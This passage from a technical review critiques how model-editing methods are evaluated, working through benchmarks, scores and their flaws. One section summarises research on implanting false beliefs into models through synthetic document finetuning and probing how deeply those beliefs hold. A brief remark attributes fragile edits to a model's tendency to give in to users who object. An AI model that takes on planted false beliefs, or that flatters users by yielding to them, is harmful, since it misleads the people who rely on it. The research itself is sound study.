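The new matches probably come from a change in answer style. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a chat model and tends to answer in sentences, while the zsRE references are short phrases. Two thousand edits with short targets may train the model to start with the bare answer. The exact match score fits this explanation because it rises from 0.2% to 5.2% at the usual λ, and preserving existing knowledge would not raise it that much. Mitchell and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their tests on T5.

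Other editors show the effect even more clearly. These are results for the same model after 2,000 zsRE edits:

| Editor | Token match (%) | Exact match (%) | Top-1 (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 38.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 5.1 | 46.0 | 0.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 6.8 | 32.6 | 0.92 |
| AdaEdit | 48.0 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 2.19 |
| RLEdit | 36.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.51 |

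AdaEdit, a variant for continuous editing, has the highest token match of the ten editors compared, but it leaves the top prediction unchanged on only 13.8% of the questions. AlphaEdit appears to preserve more than MEMIT on token match but less on both new measures. Liu and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit can only approximate the directions in which its changes are harmless.

*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores above the baseline. After 1,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, five of six editors had higher specificity than the unedited model, by at most 1.4 points.

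### Do rankings hold from one dataset to the next?

If one editor protects other knowledge better than another on MCF, it should usually do so on zsRE as well. Liu and colleagues therefore ranked ten editors on both datasets (nine for two of the models) and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ:

| Model | Customary specificity scores | KL divergence and top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|
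| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.18 | 0.72 |

Ten editors form 45 pairs. A value of 0.82 means that about 41 pairs have the same order on both datasets, and a value of 0.10 means that about 25 do, which is little better than chance.

The comparison is partly unfair to the customary scores. Each figure is an average over several measures, and one of the two customary measures is probability comparison on MCF but the token match ratio on zsRE. The other, exact match, uses the same rule on both datasets, as the new measures do. Its τ on Llama-3 is 0.28, against 0.97 for top-1 agreement, so the new measures keep a large advantage. However, exact match was unlikely to rank editors well because its scores on zsRE are so low (10% at most).

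A useful measure of specificity should rank editors consistently, but a consistent ranking does not prove that it measures specificity. Ranking the editors by how much they change the model's weights would probably give much the same order on both datasets, yet it would not show which editor had preserved more knowledge.

### What the new measures can get wrong

Both new measures use only the model's prediction for the first token after the question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this misses anything later in the answer. If the model used to answer "Illinois Institute of Technology" and now answers "Illinois State University", the first word is the same and the test may show no change. With a chat model, the first word may not be part of the answer. If the model starts with "Mike works at", a change of employer appears only at the fourth word.

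The opposite error is probably more common on zsRE. If a model switches from beginning with "The answer is" to beginning with the answer itself, its first token changes on every question, even if it has lost no knowledge. The exact match scores suggest that MEMIT's edits cause some of this. The top-1 agreement of 43.6% at the usual λ therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost more than half of its knowledge. Agreement is much higher on MCF, at 76.8%, perhaps partly because CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences, which leave less room for changes of style.

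The change of style distorts both kinds of score. It raises the token match ratio because the answers look more like the references, and it lowers top-1 agreement because they look less like the model's earlier answers. A tester could separate style from knowledge by letting the original and edited models answer freely and having a judge decide whether their answers mean the same thing.

Top-k overlap gives every token in the set the same weight, whatever its probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 98% before and after an edit, but the nine tokens behind it all change, the top-10 overlap is 10% although the model's answer is the same. If the edit only swaps "Paris" and "Rome" at the top, the top-5 overlap stays at 100% although the answer is now wrong. KL divergence avoids both errors by weighting tokens by their probability, but it has no upper limit, and it is hard to say what a value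 of 0.43 means for someone using the model.

Liu and colleagues' main evidence for the new measures is their close agreement with the regularizer, with a τ of 1.00 for all of them on Llama-3. But the regularizer penalizes changes inside the model and the new measures record changes in its output, so one would expect them to agree. The result confirms that the measures track the amount of change, but it doesn't show that they track harm. Liu and colleagues concede that the regularizer's strength doesn't fully determine specificity. On Qwen2.5 with zsRE, even the KL divergence reaches a τ of only 0.73.

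A measure of change also can't distinguish a correction from an error. Top-1 agreement falls equally whether the edit turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. This is correct for specificity in the strict sense, since the edit was not supposed to affect the question. Assessing whether the model has become less reliable also requires measuring accuracy on questions it answered correctly before the edit.

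### Testing knowledge without text

All of these tests rely on prompts that somebody has written. Liu, Chen and colleagues try to cover more of a model's knowledge by generating test inputs that don't correspond to any text. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, works on embeddings, the vectors a model converts tokens into before processing them.

Each test input consists of a CounterFact prompt's embeddings with random noise added, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise can affect the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or the whole prompt. Three noisy versions of each of 2,000 prompts give 6,000 test inputs without manual writing or labeling.

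Because these inputs have no correct answer, Liu, Chen and colleagues compare the model's internal state before and after the edit. Embedding stability is the cosine similarity between the two final hidden states, the vectors from which the model predicts the next token, with 100 meaning that they point in the same direction. Text stability is the same measure computed on 5,000 ordinary prompts from CounterFact that relate to the edited fact but have no single right answer.

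The table shows their results for Llama-3 (8B) after 1,000 edits. PRUNE and RECT are editors that limit the size of the weight changes. EVK-Edit, the researchers' own method, extends AlphaEdit with a penalty for changed predictions on noisy inputs.

| Editor | CounterFact specificity | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
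| PRUNE | 56.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| RECT | 70.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks overestimate these editors, because efficacy often exceeds 90% while the stability scores stay below 90. But a cosine similarity of 84 and a success rate of 98% measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show how much a hidden state can move before the model's answers get worse.

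The benchmark also barely changes the ranking of the editors. Text stability ranks the six in the same order as the ordinary neighbourhood score on all three models tested, and embedding stability does so on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-3, embedding stability differs only in placing AlphaEdit less than half a point behind MEMIT and RECT. This is consistent with the finding that AlphaEdit protects other knowledge less well than the usual scores suggest, but the margin is too small to be strong evidence.

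Adding noise around the edited fact has a more basic problem. If the noise is slight, the input is still effectively the edit prompt, and a good edit should change the model's response to it, just as it should for a paraphrase. If the noise is strong, the input may not resemble anything a user could type, and it is unclear why the model's response matters. The same amount of noise may also be slight for one model and strong for another, because models differ in the scale of their embeddings.

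The paper's own experiments give weak evidence of the first of these problems. Training EVK-Edit on Llama-3 with weaker noise, so that it had to preserve the model's behaviour closer to the edited fact, raised specificity on CounterFact from 77.7% to 80.3%. Generalization fell from 90.9% to 90.2%, a small drop but in the direction one would expect if some of the protected inputs were really paraphrases of the edit.

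## Long answers, real errors and challenges to the new fact

Even the stricter tests described so far usually check one short answer to one question. People also ask models for whole articles, want to correct models' actual mistakes, and argue with their answers. Several benchmarks test edited models in these situations, and the scores are often much lower than efficacy would suggest. But an unedited model can also contradict itself, misread a negation or give in to a user who objects, so the edit isn't always the cause of a low score.

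### Writing an article about the edited subject

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEME, a test in which the edited model writes two short essays, one about the edited subject and one about a closely related entity. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model writes about the tower and about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Each prompt lists properties to cover, such as a politician's party, children and place of burial, but doesn't give their values. The prompts cover 3,867 CounterFact edits and 3,522 zsRE edits.

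A rater then answers nine questions about each pair of essays on a seven-point scale. The questions cover five qualities:

- Edit consistency: the essay about the subject treats the new fact as true, and the related essay doesn't contradict it.
- Factual consistency: the other known facts are still correct.
- Internal consistency: neither essay contradicts itself or the other one.
- Topicality: each essay stays on its subject.
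- Naturalness: the text reads as if a person had written it.

Rosati and colleagues wrote essays as if the new fact were true, to see how a good edit would score. For 12 CounterFact records, computer science students rated these essays and ones that Llama-2-7b-chat wrote before any edit and after ROME edits. The human essays scored highest on every quality. The ROME-edited model's essays scored below the unedited model's on almost every quality except edit consistency and topicality. The human essays are a useful control because they show that a writer can accept the new fact and still keep most of the old ones.

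### A machine in place of the raters

The survey took each student about an hour, so Rosati and colleagues automated it. They had GPT-4 produce 7,164 ratings and trained DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to imitate them. They measured DeBERTa's agreement with the students using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Training on GPT-4's ratings alone gave 0.45, and adding human ratings gave 0.62. The paper is inconsistent about whether the second figure comes from ratings the model had not seen in training.

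The students often disagreed with one another too:

| Quality | α among the students | α between the trained model and the students |
|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Naturalness | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Topicality | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Consistency between the two essays | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Consistency within an essay | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Only edit consistency has reasonable agreement in both columns. The students agreed about internal consistency no more than they would by chance, so the automatic scores for it carry little information.

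LEME's second instrument, a classifier, is more reliable. Given an essay and one claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", it labels the essay as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Four of the researchers labelled 726 essay-claim pairs, and their agreement had an α of about 0.65. The trained classifier matched their labels 85% of the time. Judging a single claim consistently is easier than giving a consistent overall rating.

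### Long-form scores against short-form scores

Rosati and colleagues also ran the usual short tests on the same editors. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on CounterFact. Short-form scores are percentages, and long-form scores are average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the essay about the subject. IKE is the editor that puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Editor | Short: efficacy | Short: specificity | Long: edit consistency | Long: factual consistency |
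|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | | | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 31 | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| MEND | 49 | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ROME | 97 | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| IKE | 22 | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Fine-tuning has an efficacy of only 31% but the highest edit consistency. ROME and MEMIT have the best specificity, but models edited with them write essays that get far more of the subject's other facts wrong than the unedited model's essays do. The specificity test misses these errors about the edited subject because it covers only other subjects. The tests of over-attention also found the most damage on the edited subject.

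The two kinds of score are almost unrelated. Spearman's rank correlation between them, which is 1 if two measures rank everything alike and 0 if they are unrelated, never exceeds 0.17. It is 0.10 between edit consistency and efficacy, which should measure the same success. The correlations of factual and internal consistency with the short-form scores all lie between −0.08 and 0.05.

Rosati and colleagues conclude from the low correlations that their test captures something the short tests miss. Noise would also produce low correlations, and it probably does so for internal consistency, where most ratings are close to 7. It is a weaker explanation for edit consistency, because raters agreed fairly well on it.

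They also report that ROME and MEMIT cause more "factual drift" than other editors. That holds on GPT-J, but on Llama-2 fine-tuning damages the subject's other facts just as much. Part of the problem predates the edits, since the unedited model scores only 4.0 for factual consistency, the middle of the scale.

### How long answers go wrong

To see what lay behind the lowest ratings, Rosati and colleagues examined 200 cases, the 20 worst for each of five editors on two models. They found several kinds of failure:

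- Drift to another subject. After an edit that places Milan in Japan, the essay calls Milan the country's capital and then describes the government of Tokyo.
- Drift in the name. An essay about the actor Delon calls him "Deloy" and later "Deloyg".
- A new person. An edit gives the French writer Paul Guimard a birthplace in Russia, and the essay describes a cosplayer born in 1985. The related essay still describes the writer.
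- Self-contradiction. Nintendo makes the iPod in one sentence, and Apple makes it in the next.
- Conflict with other knowledge. The Dawa River is in Malta but flows into a river in Somalia.
- Too much change. An edit moves the band Barren Earth to Sydney, and the essay also replaces its members.
- Broken language. After an edit involving Boston, an essay on the politician Tony Benn uses "Boston" as the name of both his parents.

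These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because they come from the worst essays. The analysis also has no matching sample from the unedited models, which sometimes drift or contradict themselves too. The researchers sampled the text at a fairly high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, although they report that always taking the most probable token gave much worse results.

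LEME tests long output, but each edit is a single short statement. In UnKEBench, which Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced with their editor UnKE, the new knowledge is long free text. Like MULFE, UnKEBench tests whether an editor can handle information that doesn't fit into one triple.

### Errors that the model really makes

Rosati and colleagues found that few CounterFact edits replaced a fact the model could already answer correctly. Before editing, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the original answer in 18% of their sample, and GPT-J gave it in 8%. The other edits supplied an answer to a question the model couldn't answer correctly, which is a different task from overwriting a fact.

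zsRE has the opposite problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, report that Llama-2-7B scored 37.49% on it before any edit. On two other datasets, WikiData-recent and WikiBio, the model started at 47.40% and 61.35%. ROME's 96.86% on zsRE therefore doesn't mean that it corrected 97% of the model's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues describe the 37.49% as the rate of correct answers, but it probably includes partial credit, since it is close to the usual token match baselines on zsRE.

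Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from errors that each model makes. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata and dropped those with several correct objects, such as the countries with which Canada has diplomatic relations. They turned the rest into questions and kept the ones a model got wrong. This left between 12,619 and 14,366 errors each for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and they sampled about 2,000 per model. They tested the chat versions of the models and used GPT-4o to write most of the follow-up questions.

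They tested seven editors: ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt; FT-L, which fine-tunes the model with a limit on the weight changes; and FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT and GRACE.

| Dimension | What the test asks | How the editors did |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The question the model got wrong | GRACE first, then ICE, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L |
| Generalization | Rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Only ICE clearly improved on the unedited model; GRACE fell below it |
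| Portability | Questions of up to six steps | ICE improved slightly at best; most others fell below the unedited model |
| Specificity | Another fact about the same subject | FT-M and ICE did best; the rest kept under 40% of answers unchanged on Llama-3 and Mistral |
| Robustness | Up to ten rounds of challenge | ROME and MEMIT held up on two models; ICE and GRACE did poorly |

The efficacy order holds overall but varies somewhat by model. FT-M's score drops the most from the usual benchmarks, from 99.98% on zsRE to about 60% on Llama-2's and Mistral's own mistakes. These mistakes are apparently harder to correct than the zsRE results indicate, although differences in how the questions are worded and scored may explain part of the gap.

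GRACE's first place is surprising because it came last in Yang and colleagues' realistic protocol. It probably does well here because HalluEditBench tests efficacy with the same question used for the edit, which favors an editor that looks up stored questions. GRACE scores below the unedited model on generalization, which supports this explanation. A score below the unedited model is possible because, as with QAEdit, that model scores zero only on the questions in their original wording.

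The specificity ranking depends heavily on the model. LoRA ranks second of seven on Llama-2 but second to last on Mistral, so results from a single model are a poor basis for recommending an editor.

### Telling the model that it is wrong

In the robustness test, the edited model first answers the original question. The tester then objects, for instance by claiming the answer is wrong, and counts how often the model stands by its answer with a "Yes". Every editor's score dropped sharply over successive rounds on Llama-2, but the scores of ROME and MEMIT hardly changed on Llama-3 and Mistral.

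The same editing methods produced robust edits in two models and fragile ones in Llama-2, so much of the fragility may come from Llama-2's tendency to agree with users. This could be checked by challenging the unedited model in the same way on facts it already answers correctly. If it abandons those answers just as quickly, the edited fact is no more fragile than the others. The test also can't distinguish a model that keeps the edited fact from one that tends to say "Yes". That would require including some challenges to which the correct reply is "No".

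### Negated questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that many edits only make the model associate a subject with a word. Suppose an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". They also made the reverse edit, using "is not" in the edit prompt and "English" as the target, and tested the model with both prompts.

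They applied nine editors to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All nine change weights at the point where the model processes the subject. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3 gave the target after MEMIT edits. MCF is Multi-CounterFact, and Wiki-Counterfact is another set of false facts.

| Edit prompt → test prompt | MCF | zsRE | Wiki-Counterfact | MQuAKE |
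|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" → "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 96.7 |
| "is" → "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 60.0 |
| "is not" → "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 73.7 | 95.6 |
| "is not" → "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 43.6 | 79.0 |

The second and fourth rows should be low, because the edit and the test have opposite meanings. On MCF, Liu and colleagues subtract these wrong answers from the right ones to get a "rectified efficacy", which averages 22.6 points for MEMIT. The other eight editors score between 15.8 and 26.1.

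Liu and colleagues write that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, and that wrong answers are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact, but their own figures contradict this. After an ordinary edit to Llama-3, the nine editors produced the target after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of Wiki-Counterfact cases. The edits there were less successful to begin with, which may be part of the reason, but that can't explain the whole fall from 77.5% to 6.2%.

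How these editors work helps explain the failures elsewhere. Because "is" and "is not" come after the subject, the edited value is the same for both, and later layers have to handle the negation.

But unedited models may also get negated prompts wrong for facts they learned in training. The study doesn't report a baseline for how often the unedited models complete the negated prompts with their original answers. If they complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then an edited model that completes it with "English" makes the same mistake with a new fact.

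The fourth row is harder to attribute to the model, because there the editor received a negative statement and produced the positive one in 81.5% of MCF cases. This also shows a limit of the edit request, which was to make "English" likely after a given prompt and did not specify that "not" reverses the meaning.

### Judging a statement true or false

In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the edited model a whole statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked it to answer "True" or "False". The fact is the same, but the correct answer is no longer the word that the edit made more likely.

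After MEMIT edits, Llama-3 accepted 64.6% of the new statements on MCF and 32.8% on MQuAKE, compared with efficacy scores above 96%. Qwen2.5 accepted 37.3% on MCF and 14.9% on MQuAKE. On MCF, AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT with Llama-3 (76.5%) but worse with Qwen2.5 (31.2%).

The scoring rule lowers these figures somewhat, because statements that the model already called true before the edit can only reduce the score. Liu and colleagues exclude such a statement if the model still calls it true after the edit, but count it as a failure if the model now calls it false.

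The test prompt also tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker and rely on its own knowledge, and an edit may not carry over to such a different context. That would still be a failure to generalize, but it wouldn't prove that the model had learned only a link between two words. The study also doesn't test whether the edited model rejects the old statement that her mother tongue is French. Without that test, a model that had become more inclined to say "True" to everything would score well.

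### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask whether an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They call this "belief depth" and divide it into three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact withstands challenge, and whether the model's internal representation of it resembles that of genuine knowledge.

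They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than most editing studies use. Some facts are plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others are subtle technical errors or plainly absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Each comes with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, which specify some of the consequences that a bare statement leaves open.

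The study compares three ways of implanting a fact:

- Prompting: the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote to persuade the model.
- AlphaEdit: the researchers broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited these into the model.
- Synthetic document finetuning (SDF): a language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true. The researchers then train the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

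To test whether a model used the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked it for smart-oven code, a commercial bakery's safety rules, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and SDF passed such tests for most kinds of fact, but AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without making the rest consistent with it.

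The researchers challenged the new fact by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, by asking it to find the error in a text, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Unless the fact was absurd, models trained with SDF usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent. One SDF model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

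A single test of acceptance would have missed that inconsistency, which also shows why a challenge is hard to interpret. If the new fact is false, a model that changes its answer after reasoning may be drawing sound conclusions from the rest of its knowledge. It is even less surprising that prompting collapses, since one instruction can override another.

Slocum and colleagues used linear probes for the internal test. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements using only the model's internal state. The probes often could not distinguish facts implanted with SDF from genuine knowledge, but they could distinguish implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge, as well as facts supplied by a prompt.

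A probe doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answer, so it is a useful complement to the other tests. But it can only show that two internal states are similar along the direction the classifier has learned. That direction might partly track how plausible a statement is, and plausible facts were also the ones that passed.

This study does include the unedited model in its comparisons. For events after the model's training data ends, the unedited model already often favoured the false version, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. On direct questions about such events, it declined to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the finetuned model. The scores exclude refusals and ambiguous responses, so they cover only the cases in which the model gave a clear answer.

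The comparison between SDF and AlphaEdit is also unequal. SDF trains the model on tens of thousands of documents, whereas AlphaEdit uses a list of short claims in a format built for single facts. The result supports SDF for implanting a detailed story but doesn't show that AlphaEdit fails at the small corrections it was designed for. Without the added web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, SDF also caused the model to bring up the implanted fact in response to unrelated questions.

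### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Findings of ACL, 2026) argues that reproducing the target answer is weak evidence that an edit has changed the model's memory. Its test, SA-MCQ, is a multiple-choice question with the unedited model's answer as option A and the target as option B. For "Which fictional universe does Superman belong to?", the options are "New Gods" and "DC Universe". A second version adds an "uncertain" option.

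The paper uses the term "surface compliance" for cases in which the edited model generates the target but doesn't choose it from the list. The main experiment made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three editors. These are the percentages:

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | LLM judge | Target chosen in SA-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
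| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

The results for RLEdit and UltraEdit support the paper's argument. Models edited with either method produce the target in most cases of free generation, but in SA-MCQ they choose it only slightly more often than the unedited model does. The results for AlphaEdit don't support the argument, since its score in SA-MCQ is about the same as in free generation. The paper calls surface compliance "pervasive", but on these figures it is a serious problem for two of the three editors.

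The RLEdit results also show that a model can give the target a much higher probability than the original answer without reliably choosing the target from a list. On the edit prompts, the target's log-probability exceeded the original answer's by 8.17 on average, which makes the target typically about 3,500 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. The model still chose the target from the list in fewer than half the cases.

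The paper's text states that RLEdit and UltraEdit choose the target less often than the unedited model, but their scores in the figures above are 8 and 4 points higher. The paper describes several experiments on selected subsets of the edits, which may explain the difference. The unedited model also gets 18.1% on exact match, even though the researchers chose records in which its own answer differs from the target. Either the score gives partial credit or the model's answer changes with the prompt.

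As a baseline, the unedited model picked the target over its own earlier answer in about a third of cases, so some disagreement between the answers it generates and the ones it chooses is normal. A model may also select a true answer from a list that it wouldn't generate by itself. Changing the order of the options shifted the unedited model's average by only one to two points, but the paper doesn't report the same check for the edited models.

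SA-MCQ also tests only the model's output, so failing it shows that the new answer doesn't carry over to this format, but can't show what the model has stored. Passing it isn't conclusive either, as AlphaEdit's results in different studies suggest. AlphaEdit does well when the model has to choose between two short answers, but badly when the model has to use a detailed new fact in other tasks. The main advantage of SA-MCQ is its speed. The run took 0.88 minutes, compared with an estimated 651 minutes for an LLM judge assessing the answers one at a time.

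The same paper adds short passages to the prompt to see how easily they change the model's choice. A passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, well below the unedited model's 14.0% with the same kind of passage. An irrelevant passage cut AlphaEdit's score only to 69.4%. The comparison with the unedited model is better evidence of a fragile edit than the drop itself, because the prompt tells the model to use the information it receives. The unedited model also follows passages, choosing the target in 88.5% of cases when a passage supports it.

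The researchers edited the same 1,000 facts three times: first to the target, then to a false answer, and then back to the target. AlphaEdit's score fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the third, RLEdit's from 41.9% to 27.8%, and UltraEdit's from 37.3% to 34.2%. The paper attributes the losses to traces left by the conflicting edits. But each model had received 3,000 edits by the third round, and that number alone could have the same effect. Replacing the second round with 1,000 unrelated edits, and adding another 1,000 before the first round, would help separate the two explanations.

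## Many edits and the model's general abilities

Keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and each one can disturb earlier edits or damage unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Under the realistic protocol, ROME and MEMIT each succeed on about 60% of QAEdit questions after a single edit and about 0.1% after 1,000 edits. Newer editors keep working after many more edits, but the papers that introduce them mostly use lenient scoring rules.

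### Applying many edits and testing them

Single edits can't interfere with one another, because each goes into a fresh copy of the model. In batch editing, the editor calculates one change to the weights for all the requests. In sequential editing, every change starts from weights that earlier edits have altered.

Many papers combine batch and sequential editing. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments by making 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100, which changed the weights 20 times. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one by one and so changed the weights 1,000 times. Both count as sequential editing, so the number of edits alone doesn't show how often the weights changed.

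The tester also has to decide when to check each edit. Let aᵢ(t) be 1 if the model answers the question for edit i correctly after t edits, and 0 otherwise. For T edits, there are two possible scores:

- Just after each edit: (1/T) Σ aᵢ(i)
- After all the edits: (1/T) Σ aᵢ(T)

After 1,000 edits, a model that retained only the latest 100 would score 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. The second score matters more to users, while the first shows whether the model still accepts new edits.

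In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8b with 100 QAEdit questions in five batches, retesting all earlier batches after adding each new one. The first batch scored well initially, but its score fell sharply as more batches were added. Later batches scored lower from the start.

Testing a model after only one edit can easily miss harm that builds up in this way. Suppose each new edit has a 0.5% chance of breaking any earlier one. After 1,000 edits, the first edit would have a 0.995⁹⁹⁹, or 0.7%, chance of still working, and on average only about 20% of all the edits would still work.

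Later edits may also be more likely to cause harm. MEND's auxiliary network and MEMIT's statistics about other facts both come from the original model, so they fit the edited model less well as its weights change.

### A thousand edits, one after another

For their main sequential test, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 QAEdit questions that all three of their models had answered wrongly. This table compares the results with those for single edits. The figures are percentages under the realistic protocol, calculated by averaging the published results over the models.

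| Editor | Efficacy: 1 edit → 1,000 edits | Specificity: 1 edit → 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 57.8 → 40.5 | 80.0 → 9.3 |
| MEND | 43.9 → 0.0 | 89.0 → 0.0 |
| ROME | 61.0 → 0.1 | 93.6 → 1.0 |
| MEMIT | 58.8 → 0.1 | 89.9 → 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.6 → 1.8 | 100 → 100 |
| WISE | 12.0 → 10.9 | 96.0 → 9.7 |

The paper calls every editor except FT-M nearly unusable and gives their average efficacy as 9.3%, but the results in its table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is 2.8%, and most of that comes from WISE.

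FT-M keeps the highest efficacy, at 40.5%, and models edited with it answer 37.1% of the rephrased questions correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way FT-M trains the current weights directly at every step, without statistics from the original model. But FT-M changes about nine in ten answers to unrelated questions, so the edited model would be of little use. Its efficacy also varies widely between models, from 53.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat to 22.9% on Llama-3-8b.

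GRACE has perfect specificity but an efficacy of only about 2%, close to what an editor that does nothing would score. Its codebook rarely takes effect when the prompt includes an instruction. This also happens with single edits, so the number of edits isn't the cause of the low efficacy. GRACE's perfect specificity also inflates the paper's average, which is 21.3% with GRACE and about 4% without it.

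The results for the same 1,000 edits are very different under the customary protocol. FT-M scores 95.3% for efficacy, so it appears to have almost no problem. GRACE's efficacy falls from 99.1% after single edits to 38.5%. The test question in this protocol is identical to the edit prompt, so storing many edits seems to interfere even with looking up an exact match.

WISE's specificity depends heavily on which facts it edits. After 1,000 zsRE edits, it kept at least 97% of the unrelated answers on each model, but after 1,000 QAEdit edits, it kept between 0.3% and 18.4%. Both tests draw their unrelated questions from zsRE. QAEdit's search and trivia questions may resemble these unrelated questions more closely than zsRE's templates do, which would make it harder for WISE's router to distinguish edited questions from unrelated ones.

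### Why batch size helps one editor and hurts another

Larger batches mean fewer successive changes to the weights, but they don't help every editing method. Yang and colleagues varied the batch size on Llama-3-8b and found that MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Both got much worse as the batch size moved away from these settings. Neither reached 30% efficacy with 1,000 edits.

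The likely reason is that MEMIT works out a new value for each fact separately and then fits all the values together, whereas FT-M reduces the total error over the batch, which can leave some individual facts wrong. MEND scored zero at every batch size, from 1 to 16.

Like FT-M, LocFT-BF fine-tunes in small batches, but it passes over all the edits repeatedly. It did far better in free generation, so fine-tuning in batches doesn't have to fail. A MEMIT user who keeps the original model could reapply the full list of edits to it in one batch whenever a new request arrives. This avoids sequential editing but repeats all the earlier work.

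### Tests of general ability

Specificity tests mostly ask about individual facts. To find out whether an edited model can still do other things, researchers use standard benchmarks:

- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.
- GSM8K has school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve.
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
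- GLUE is a collection of language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Perplexity is a cheaper measure because it requires only ordinary text, without questions or answers. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ given w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A sharp rise in perplexity shows that the model is broken, as with the LoRA edits to GPT-J described earlier. But because perplexity is averaged over general text, it can miss the loss of a specialized skill such as solving equations.

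These tests also need a pre-edit baseline, since a score that starts near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiments, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL had low HellaSwag scores that barely changed over 10,000 edits. Llama-3 (8B) started much higher and gradually fell to about their level. The stable scores of the two older models are therefore poor evidence that the edits were harmless.

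### The warnings of 2024

Two papers from January 2024 drew attention to this damage. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compared single, batch and sequential editing on models such as GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary of the paper, a single editing operation changed less than 1% of LLaMA-1's weights but reduced accuracy on other tasks to nearly zero.

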